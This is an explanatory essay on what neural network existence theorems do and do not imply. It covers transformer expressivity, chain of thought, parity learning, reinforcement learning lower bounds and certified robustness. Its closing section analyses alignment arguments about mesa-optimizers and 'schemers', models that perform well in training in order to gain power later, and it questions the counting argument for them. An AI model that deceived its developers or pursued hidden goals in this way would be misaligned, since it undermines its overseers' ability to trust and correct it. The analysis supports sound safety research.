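Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved a version of the classical theorem for transformers. If the number of tokens is fixed and the inputs come from a bounded region, then for every continuous function from sequences to sequences and every tolerance, some transformer has an average error below that tolerance. Each layer can be as small as two attention heads of size one and four hidden neurons.

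The difficult part of the proof is handling context. The token "I" starts out as the same vector in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", but the target may require different outputs. The proof first rounds every input number to a grid. Attention layers then give each position a number that is unique to the whole sequence, and the small ReLU networks turn that number into the right output. This is another lookup table, and the number of layers grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For n tokens of d numbers each and a grid spacing of δ, the construction needs on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) layers. For ten tokens of one number each and a spacing of 0.1, that is about 10¹¹ layers. Yun and colleagues point out that the exponential growth is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous targets.

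The other existence theorem is about Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any algorithm. A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that imitates it, with one layer for reading the input and three for generating the output. The transformer has no tape, so each output vector records one step of the machine. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the head's past movements to get its current position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote at that step.

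This network doesn't grow with the length of the input, but it needs unlimited output steps and numbers with unlimited digits. It also uses hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score. Pérez and colleagues showed that the theorem is false with a fixed number of digits. They also showed that without position encodings, a transformer's output depends only on the proportions of the symbols, so it cannot tell "ab" from "aabb" or determine whether the number of a's is even. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a theorem from this year shows that ordinary softmax attention is enough, and so are numbers whose length grows like the logarithm of the number of tokens, though the number of steps must still be unlimited.

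### Answering in one pass

A transformer that has to answer immediately is much weaker. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, assumed numbers with on the order of log n bits for n tokens, which is enough to write down any position in the text. They proved that every yes-or-no problem such a transformer can solve, with a fixed number of layers, belongs to a class called TC⁰. Four classes matter here, and each contains the one above it:

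| Class | What can solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers | Are all the bits 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same, with majority gates added | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| L | A computer whose working memory grows only like log n | Does a road network connect two towns? |
| P | A computer that runs for polynomial time | Does a statement follow from given facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C"? |

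The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Attention averages n numbers, which majority gates can do in a fixed number of layers, so the whole transformer becomes a circuit with a fixed number of layers. If the numbers have a fixed number of bits, the transformer is confined to AC⁰, which doesn't contain the majority function.

If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most computer scientists believe, then no transformer of this kind can solve the last problem in the table for all input lengths. Under a similar assumption, it cannot keep track of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. Nobody has proved either assumption. The limits concern exact answers on long inputs, so a large transformer may do well at every length that matters in practice.

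Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train. Within a layer, no position has to wait for another, so hardware can process all the tokens at once. But when each step of a computation needs the result of the previous one, the transformer can carry out only as many steps as it has layers.

### Chain of thought as extra computation

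A language model can get around this by writing intermediate tokens before its answer and reading them as further input, which is called chain of thought. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers and can carry a result forward. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds:

| Intermediate steps for n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
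|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside L |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of internal states, such as the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Like Pérez and colleagues' construction, theirs simulates a Turing machine, but it has to find the right earlier step with limited precision. Attention computes averages, so at position i the transformer represents the head's location q only as the fraction q/i, and fractions from different positions are hard to compare. For example, a location of 3 is 0.3 at position 10 and 0.06 at position 50. But the transformer also computes 1/i, and the pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.06, 0.02) point in the same direction. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector, makes them identical. The construction uses a slightly generalised form of this step,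 and attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even slightly longer chains let transformers solve more problems. For any reasonable number of steps r that is at least the input length n, and any ε > 0, transformers can solve more problems with r^(1+ε) steps than with r. Earlier results already implied this for r⁹ steps, because Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. The proof narrows the gap by contradiction. Suppose r^(1+ε) steps added nothing to r. Padding an input with blank symbols makes the same computation short relative to the input's length, so r^(1+2ε) steps would add nothing to r^(1+ε). Repeating the argument would eventually show that r⁹ steps add nothing to r, which is false. The theorem doesn't identify any everyday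 task that needs the longer chain.

In all these proofs, as in other constructions whose layers run gradient descent on examples in the prompt, a person chooses the weights.

### A class of targets that training recovers

Gradient descent provably finds transformer weights that reproduce some simple target functions. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on data generated by a fixed function, called the "teacher". For each output position, the teacher averages K particular input vectors out of D, multiplies the average by a fixed matrix and may apply a ReLU. Teachers of this form include functions that average selected tokens, as well as some layers used for images and graphs.

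Training recovers both the choice of positions and the matrix. After T steps, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by an amount of order 1/T. Softmax weights are always positive, so a transformer can approach but never exactly match a teacher that ignores some positions, much as sigmoid networks approach x².

The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, exact gradients over the whole distribution, and attention weights that depend only on position, not content. Zhang and colleagues also observed the predicted convergence in experiments that did not meet all these assumptions. The targets are easy, though, because they involve no chain of dependent steps and small changes in the input change the output only slightly.

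### Parity and fragile weights

The parity of all n bits is a harder test for transformers, although it is in TC⁰ and recurrent networks learn it easily. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak wrote down weights that let a transformer compute this parity at any length, but they could not find such weights by training.

Hahn and Rofin (2024) explained this in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* using average sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For 1,000-bit inputs, it is 1,000 for parity, about 25 for majority, and 1 for the function that returns the first bit.

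Attention averages its inputs, so a single bit usually has little influence on the result. If we write 1,000 bits as 1 and −1, flipping one changes their mean by 0.002. To compute parity, the transformer has to turn that tiny change into the opposite answer. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by its spread, which greatly amplifies small differences when the spread is very small. But a slight change in the weights can make the spread much larger, and then the amplification is lost.

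Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility is unavoidable. Suppose a transformer computes parity, and we nudge all its weights in a random direction. However small the nudge, on long enough inputs the average squared change in the output is about 1, the same size as the error of a network that always answers 0. This holds at least if the vectors are long compared with the number of layers. Almost all the weights around an exact solution are therefore useless on long inputs. This also explains why a transformer trained on short strings usually fails on longer ones, since even a tiny deviation from the exact solution ruins it.

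Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each length. For parity, the solutions became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer, and in runs on 25 bits, fragility rose sharply just as the loss dropped to zero. For majority, the first bit and the mean, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased with length. The experiments also show that training can find parity on short strings, although Hahn and Rofin kept only the runs that succeeded. Their theorem describes the loss near a solution, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove that training will miss that solution.

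*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects the fragility to how some transformers compute parity. After attention, the small ReLU network stores the odd-or-even pattern directly, much like the zigzag formula earlier. More bits mean more oscillations, which should make the loss curve more steeply around the solution. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that the sensitivity of multiplication and of finding a median, like that of parity, grows in proportion to the length of the input, although both problems are in TC⁰.

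### The globality barrier

Some tasks are hard because no small part of the input gives any clue to the answer. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) measure this with the globality degree, which is roughly the smallest number of tokens that, together with how often each token appears in the input, give noticeable information about the answer.

Suppose the input lists 20 roads in random order, and they form either one loop through 20 towns or two loops through ten towns each. Any nine of the roads look statistically the same in both cases, so a learner has to combine at least ten to find any pattern. A task's globality degree measures how much of the input a learner must combine in this way, beyond knowing how often each token appears. Abbe and colleagues found in experiments, and proved under additional assumptions, that transformers trained from scratch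 cannot efficiently learn tasks with a high globality degree. This barrier differs from the one Hahn and Rofin describe, which concerns sensitivity. The parity of all the bits has the highest possible sensitivity, but its globality degree is zero because the token counts alone determine the answer.

A person can solve the loop puzzle by starting in one town and following the roads one at a time. But Abbe and colleagues found that giving a transformer room for intermediate tokens does not overcome the barrier if the training data do not show what to write there. Training on the complete steps can overcome it, though the trained model may generalise poorly to inputs unlike the training examples. They therefore propose an "inductive scratchpad", in which the network computes each new step from only the question and the previous step.

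### Why intermediate steps make parity learnable

Intermediate steps remove the fragility that Hahn and Rofin found. If a transformer writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Each step's sensitivity therefore stays bounded however long the string is. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, these solutions remained robust even at around 300 bits.

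Intermediate steps also help when the learner doesn't know which bits count. Noam Wies and colleagues proved in 2023 that a recurrent network can efficiently learn such parities if the training data include the intermediate results. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, which needs only one gradient step if it receives the correct earlier results during training.

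To see where the signal comes from, suppose the target is the product of 15 unknown bits out of 30, with each bit written as 1 or −1. The training data give the running product after each of the 15 bits. At each step, the network receives the correct product so far and has to predict the next one, which is that product times one unknown bit. It therefore has to find one bit among 30, instead of one set among 155 million sets of 15.

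The gradient reflects this difference. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights are all 1, as in Barak and colleagues' analysis, and the running product is an independent 31st input. The slope's magnitude is then about 0.07 for the running product and the correct bit, and about 0.0025 for every other bit. Averaging over 10,000 examples gives a random error of about 0.007, so the correct bit is easy to find. For a random parity of 30 bits without intermediate steps, a typical slope is below 0.00003.

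Training on written steps also avoids the tradeoff between parallel training and long computations. The data already contains the correct steps, so a model can be trained on all of them at once. It has to produce steps one after another only when it generates them itself.

### Four-digit multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared training with and without steps on the same small transformer. It had two layers with four attention units each, and the task was to multiply two four-digit numbers, with 80,800 training examples. They trained it in three ways:

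| Training | Products entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | About 1% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| Questions and answers, plus an extra loss for running sums | 99% |

In the second method, the examples at first contained the complete written calculation. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the calculation, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, the network gave correct products with no written steps.

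The first network got about 81% of individual digits right, but 60 passes did not improve its results. It was also wrong on about 99% of its training examples, so it had not overfitted. The network was large enough, because the second method found excellent weights for one of the same size. Almost all of its error was therefore optimisation error, in the terms of the first section.

Multiplying 12 by 34 shows what the network has to learn. The last digit comes from 2 × 4 = 8. The tens come from 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds come from 1 × 3 plus the carry, so the running sums are 8, 10 and 4, and the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digit pairs. The network trained only on answers learned the three rightmost digits and the leftmost one, but never the four in the middle.

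The third method's extra loss trained some attention units to produce the running sums, without any written calculation. Bai and colleagues also examined the network trained on disappearing steps. Its first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at earlier positions, and its second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. The network represents the digits using waves, as the networks that learned modular addition do.

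They report that a network with 12 layers also stayed at about 1%, and conclude that a larger network doesn't help. But they cite an earlier experiment in which a model with two billion weights reached 95%, so their conclusion may not hold for much larger models.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes their diagnosis that transformers struggle to connect distant digits. It attributes the distance to writing the digits in a single line. If we arrange the products of digit pairs in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication uses only neighbouring entries, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Both explanations fit the experiment, in which the transformer could represent multiplication all along.

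Today's language models don't have this weakness in ordinary use. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, so they can multiply step by step, and many can run code to do the arithmetic instead. Bai and colleagues noted in 2025 that some commercial models solved such problems, possibly with tools. Their result applies to a network that learns from answers alone and has to give the product without writing out intermediate steps.

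The globality barrier also does not apply directly to these models, because it concerns transformers trained from scratch. Language models first train on human text, which contains many worked solutions. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards chains of thought that lead to correct answers. This can improve a method the model already uses occasionally, but if none of its attempts succeeds, a reward based only on the final answer provides no training signal.

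## From 2019: optimal policies and provably robust networks that exist but must still be found

Learning is hard for any system that almost never receives a reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The optimal value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. An agent that knew these values would only have to pick the action with the highest one.

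There are usually far too many states to store every value, so practitioners describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, and estimate the value as a weighted sum of them. The features might come from the last hidden layer of a trained network. A learning problem is realizable if the class of functions the learner searches contains the correct answer, which here means that some set of d weights gives the optimal values. If someone supplied the correct values for d suitable examples, we could find those weights by solving d linear equations, but a reinforcement learner has to find informative examples itself.

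### One rewarding leaf in a huge tree

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses a binary tree to show how hard it can be to find an optimal policy. Suppose the agent turns left or right 30 times and ends at one of about a billion leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The agent has a complete map of the tree but doesn't know which leaf gives the reward. A path with 29 correct turns gets the same reward as one with none, so the agent has to try about half a billion leaves on average.

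The optimal policy nevertheless needs only one weight per level if the single feature is 1 for left and −1 for right, so 30 signs represent it exactly.

The optimal values are also nearly linear in a modest number of features. We can give each leaf a random vector of length 1, whose roughly 16,600 entries are its features. In so many dimensions, the inner product of any two of the billion vectors is almost certainly between −0.1 and 0.1. If the weights equal the vector of the leaf with the reward, the weighted sum is 1 at that leaf and within 0.1 of 0 at all the others. This works whichever leaf has the reward, so the features give no information about where it is. Du and colleagues point out that almost any choice of features makes the tree hard in this way.

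A single expert demonstration would reveal all 30 turns. More generally, imitating an expert takes only polynomially many examples when the optimal policy is linear.

### When the values are exactly linear

The problem can remain hard even without the error of 0.1. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features or the number of steps, whichever gives the smaller figure. This holds even if the optimal values are exactly linear and a simulator lets the learner try any action in any state.

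In their example, one secret action is the best choice in every state. It pays a reward at once and ends the game. The other actions pay nothing until the last step, where they have a tiny chance of a reward. With 20 steps, about 16,600 features and a billion actions, that chance is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the learner can hardly learn anything except by trying the secret action. Their proof implies that the learner needs at least about 75 million queries on average. With twice as many features, 30 steps and correspondingly more actions, it needs at least about 8 × 10¹⁶.

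In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) showed that the number of queries needed can still be exponential when the number of actions grows only like d^(1/4) or the square root of the number of steps, whichever is smaller. With a fixed number of actions, they found methods that need only a polynomial number of queries for several versions of the problem.

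Additional assumptions can also make learning feasible. The table shows how much data a learner needs when the optimal values are exactly linear:

| Additional assumption | Learning by playing from the start | Learning with a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exponential | Exponential |
| The best action always wins by a fixed margin | Exponential | Polynomial |
| Rewards and next states involve no chance | Polynomial | Polynomial |
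| The values of every policy are linear, not just the optimal one | Polynomial | Polynomial |

The margin makes the best action easy to recognise only if the learner can reach the states where it needs to check. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that without a simulator, a learner may almost never reach those states.

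When nothing is random, each wrong prediction gives the learner an exact new equation for the weights, much as each example does in Gaussian elimination for parity. The learner needs at most d such equations. The binary tree is also deterministic, but making its values exactly linear for every possible rewarding leaf would require as many features as there are leaves.

The last row holds, for example, if the rewards and next-state probabilities are linear in the features, as in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019). For the general case without a simulator, *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, 2023) gave a method that needs little data but too much computation. The assumption is also hard to weaken. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) proved that when only a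 restricted set of policies has linear values, finding a policy nearly as good as the best in that set is NP-hard, even with a simulator.

### Why reinforcement learning works on language models

A language model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step, so its tree of possible answers is much larger than the one above. Reinforcement learning still works because the model has already learned from human text which branches are promising. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measured this advantage by a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of a response's probability under the desired policy to its probability under the starting model. If the desired policy gives a certain proof half the time and the starting model gives it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is at least 500,000.

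Foster and colleagues studied a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. In the worst case, every algorithm must draw a number of samples about equal to the coefficient or to a limit set by the size of the rewards and the penalty for departing from the starting model, whichever is smaller. Clever exploration can reduce the number of answers someone has to grade, but not the number the model has to generate. They also found an algorithm whose computation grows polynomially with the coefficient, so a good enough starting model makes the search feasible.

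### What an agent's performance implies

These results concern how hard it is to obtain a good policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead studied agents that already perform well. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode a model of its environment, however it was trained.

Their environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. From the agent's choices alone, we can then estimate the probability p that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

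√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the error is at most about 0.053.

The proof has the agent bet on the outcomes of its actions. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.3. The robot will push the door 100 times, and we let it choose between two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. It cannot influence the count, so an optimal robot picks the likelier outcome, which is "more than k" up to k = 29 and "at most k" from k = 30. The switch at 30 out of 100 reveals the probability of 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.2 may bet wrongly when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, but its switch must still fall between k = 29 and k = 31.

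The theorem's premise is about how well the agent performs, and no existence theorem can establish that. For any such environment and any finite list of goals, an optimal policy exists, and a large enough network could represent it. A network from the same family with random starting weights could also represent that policy if its weights were changed in the right way, but before training it contains no information about the door. To apply the theorem, we need evidence that the trained agent succeeds.

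*World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers an agent that falls well short of the required performance on every goal in a set. We can then construct an inaccurate model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal. So a model that explains an agent's choices need not be correct unless we have checked that the agent succeeds in the real environment.

Testing every goal would be impossible, but the proof uses only a small set of n goals. The result also seems to hold when agents fail on some goals. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues found that every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version that requires good performance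 only on average.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state. For random choices, δ must be below ½. Some such limit is necessary because, in the bets, an agent that knows nothing about the door can toss a fair coin between the two goals and succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance.

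The horizon of the agent's goals also matters. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the next state while its policy gives no useful bound on the probabilities. They also state that their main theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. The theorem concerns only the information we can recover from the agent's choices, not whether the network searches internally.

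### Networks that a simple check can certify

For robustness too, the existence of a suitable network does not guarantee good performance. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. To rule this out for a given photograph, we need a proof that covers every small change, because testing many of them might miss one that causes an error.

Interval analysis can produce such a proof with little computation. It replaces each input with a range and works out, one operation at a time, a range for every neuron's output. If the correct class always scores higher than the others, no change within the input ranges can alter the answer. But the method ignores how numbers depend on each other. For x − x with x between 0 and 1, it returns the range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

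Networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in what the check can prove about them. These two both return 1 for negative x, fall to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stay at 0:

- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))
- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

For x between 0 and 2, interval analysis gives the correct range of 0 to 1 for the nested formula, but −1 to 2 for the sum. An ordinary universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network with nearly the right outputs exists, but not that interval analysis will give an accurate range for it.

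Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that such a network always exists too. For every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box of inputs. The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from bumps on a grid. With ten inputs and 11 grid points per axis, the grid contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ boxes, and a slice may need a bump for each.

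Baader and colleagues conclude that if an accurate network is robust, there is another network that is just as accurate and that the interval check can certify. If we fail to find such a network, either the one we trained was too small or the training failed. The theorem adds no robustness, though. If small changes to the input alter the function's answer, correct bounds will show this.

The failure to find the network should not be surprising. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zi Wang, 2020) extended the existence theorem to other activation functions and proved that no efficient method can construct these networks in general. Suppose a function returns 1 when its input meets a long list of logical conditions and 0 otherwise. If we could quickly build a network with accurate interval bounds for this function, computing the bounds once over the whole input range would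 show whether any input meets all the conditions, which is an NP-complete problem. Replacing interval analysis with a more sophisticated check doesn't remove the difficulty.

The interval check also has limits that no training method can overcome. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) found in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about its robustness that the check cannot prove. This is compatible with the existence theorem, which lets us choose the network after the tolerance and allows the bounds to be slightly wrong. Here the network is fixed first, and we then look for such a statement. The paper also gives sets of well-separated points that no network with one hidden layer can be proven to classify robustly by this method, even though one hidden layer is enough for universal approximation.

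Early results from certified training were far below what the existence theorem allows. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In 2018 the best network of this kind classified 49.49% of the unaltered photographs correctly, while ordinary networks classified more than 95% correctly. Researchers could certify the 2018 network's answer for 32.04% of the photographs, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. By 2021, progress had stagnated, according to Mirman and colleagues.

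If a trained network passes a check, the result is valid no matter how training found the weights, provided that the check accounts for rounding. Classical approximation theorems assume exact real numbers, which computers do not use. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that networks certifiable by interval analysis still exist when every operation rounds its result. The theorem covers most activation functions in practical use, and even the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged, because rounding provides the nonlinearity a network needs. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 8,388,608 to a number and then subtracting it again turns 0.3 into 0 and 0.7 into 1, much like a threshold neuron.

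## From 2019: alignment arguments that begin with what a network could implement

Some people who argue about dangerous AI reason that because a network could implement something harmful, such as a plan to deceive its developers, we should expect it to. Similar reasoning would lead us to expect the next trained network to be certifiably robust, because such networks exist for every continuous target, but nobody expects that.

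To get from "some network does X" to "expect X", we need four more claims. Each of them fails in some known case:

| Claim | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| A network of feasible size does X | An arbitrary rule for labelling black-and-white images of 784 pixels |
| Training can reach such a network | The parity of 15 unknown bits out of 30 |
| Training favours it over other networks that fit the data equally well | The lookup table for addition modulo 113, which training eventually replaces with trigonometry |
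| X persists on inputs unlike the training data | The network for x²/2, which returns about 0.49 at x = 10 |

A universal approximation theorem supports none of the four. But if researchers find X inside a trained network, that settles the first two without a theorem.

Cotra (2021), in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, says that a large enough network can represent virtually any function, but warns that a network for "insightful policy analysis" might need a computer the size of Saturn, or might be small but astronomically unlikely for SGD to find. She expects a feasible size because the human brain does such work and, by her estimate, isn't astronomically powerful. The brain is weaker evidence that gradient descent can find the weights, because evolution produced it by other means. Language models have since been trained by gradient descent to write policy analysis, which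 answers much of that question.

### Networks that search

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that tries out moves and scores the results is an optimizer, but a bottle cap isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. Gradient descent is also an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the weights. If gradient descent produces a network that itself searches, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses to score options is its mesa-objective.

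Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, and training only requires that a search guided by it score well on the training data. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things would do equally well in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent would still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

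This definition concerns a network's internal workings, whereas universal approximation theorems concern only which function it computes. Lookup tables are universal, yet Hubinger and colleagues point out that a table that learns each output separately can never be a mesa-optimizer. So universality does not imply that a network searches, or even that it could.

They do offer a reason why training might favour search. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training has P bits of "optimization power" to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. Training can tune the responses directly, which divides the power among N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of search for itself in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

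(P − f(x))/N + x

If P = 10,000 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x², then with ten situations the best choice is x = 5. This gives 1,002.5 bits per situation, compared with 1,000 from tuning alone, so search adds little. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives 10 bits per situation and putting everything into search gives 100, so a network gains more from search when its environment is more varied.

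Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and its result depends heavily on f. If f doubled with every extra bit of search, the best total for 1,000 situations would be about 19 bits, still nearly twice what tuning gives. But f could also far exceed the available optimization power, even for a short algorithm, because gradient descent has to get there by small steps. They call this problem reachability. A mesa-optimizer is reachable only if performance keeps roughly rising along some path to it, and they warn that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all.

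Unlike staircase targets, parity has no such path, because finding some of the bits brings no improvement. Search in chess might resemble a staircase, because looking one move ahead already helps and looking two moves ahead helps more. Nobody has shown whether planning in general is more like parity or a staircase.

What a network learns also depends on inductive bias. Writing out the route through a maze with a million left-or-right turns takes a million bits, while a general path-finding program takes a few thousand. A training procedure biased toward short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it saw only one. A bias toward fast computation has the opposite effect, since search takes time. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. The claim that training favours simple solutions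 therefore supports opposite predictions, depending on whether "simple" means a short program or a small circuit.

### Larger models

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that larger model capacity makes mesa-optimizers more likely, provided there is an incentive for training to find them. They define capacity as how large a set of algorithms training can find, and add in brackets "or how expressive the model space is". The claim is close to true by definition under the first meaning, but it doesn't follow under the second, because a network can represent algorithms that training doesn't find. The 300 ReLU neurons in the 2017 parity experiment could represent every parity of 30 bits, and training found none of them.

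Size sometimes helps training find a solution. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir's larger networks learned faster, and a wider network can need fewer examples to find a parity. But the 2019 argument also gives a reason to expect larger networks to be less likely to learn search. A small network has to compress its policy, and search takes less room than a long list of responses, while a larger network has room for the list. We don't know which effect is stronger, so we can't say whether size makes search more or less likely.

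Memory is a clearer case. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to favour mesa-optimizers, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a search. Language models that write long chains of thought can save many more intermediate results than most networks could in 2019.

*The case for studying mesa optimization* leaves out the provisos. It predicts that as the class of models grows, gradient descent is "bound to hit" powerful optimizers that don't share our values. If a larger class contained a million times as many such optimizers but a billion times as many other networks, a network picked at random would be about a thousand times less likely to be one of these optimizers. Training doesn't pick at random, so these two numbers alone wouldn't be enough to work out its chance of finding one.

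### Two networks that agree in training

The red doors make a small example that we can follow all the way through training. Suppose a network scores each object by

w₁d + w₂r

where d is 1 for a door and r is 1 for something red, and both are otherwise 0. The score should be 1 for doors and 0 for everything else. In the training data, every door is red and nothing else is. The weights (1, 0) detect doors, and the weights (0, 1) detect redness. Both networks have zero loss on every training input, but they give opposite answers for a blue door and for a red wall.

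A perfect training score cannot prove that we have a door detector, however many examples of this sort we collect, because the redness detector would also score perfectly. But we cannot infer from the redness detector's existence how likely training is to produce it.

For that we have to look at the training. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent changes them by equal amounts, because d and r are always equal in the data. It stops at (½, ½), which is neither detector and gives both a blue door and a red wall a score of ½. Now suppose the camera's red signal is ten times as strong, so that r is 10 for red objects. The network can still represent both detectors, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), but training now ends at (1/101, 10/101), and 99% of a red door's score comes from its colour. The stronger signal only makes colour easier to read, and doesn't change what the network can represent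 or the number of rivals.

The data can also remove the ambiguity. If even 2% of the training examples are red walls, (1, 0) is the only setting with zero loss, and gradient descent will find it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of fetching the coin, and moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. The remedy works for rival solutions that someone thinks of, or that varied data happen to separate from the intended one.

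### Counting the goals

With more complicated goals, nobody can follow the training in this way, so some people count the possibilities instead. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses such an argument about schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model whose goal is to collect the coins will do well. So will a model with almost any long-term goal, if it works out that doing well now will help it pursue that goal after training. There are far more goals of the second kind, so, other things being equal, we should expect a schemer.

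Carlsmith calls this the "strict counting argument" and hesitates to accept it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select each model. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may prefer Mexican food.

Even a huge ratio may be easy to overcome. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of candidates, 100 steps would cancel the advantage. A very large training run may take more than a million steps. This assumes that the candidates differ in a way that affects training. In the red-door example, colour and shape both fit perfectly, so no number of steps would shift weight from colour to shape. Carlsmith suggests that the extra reasoning a schemer must do could provide such a difference, because it uses computation.

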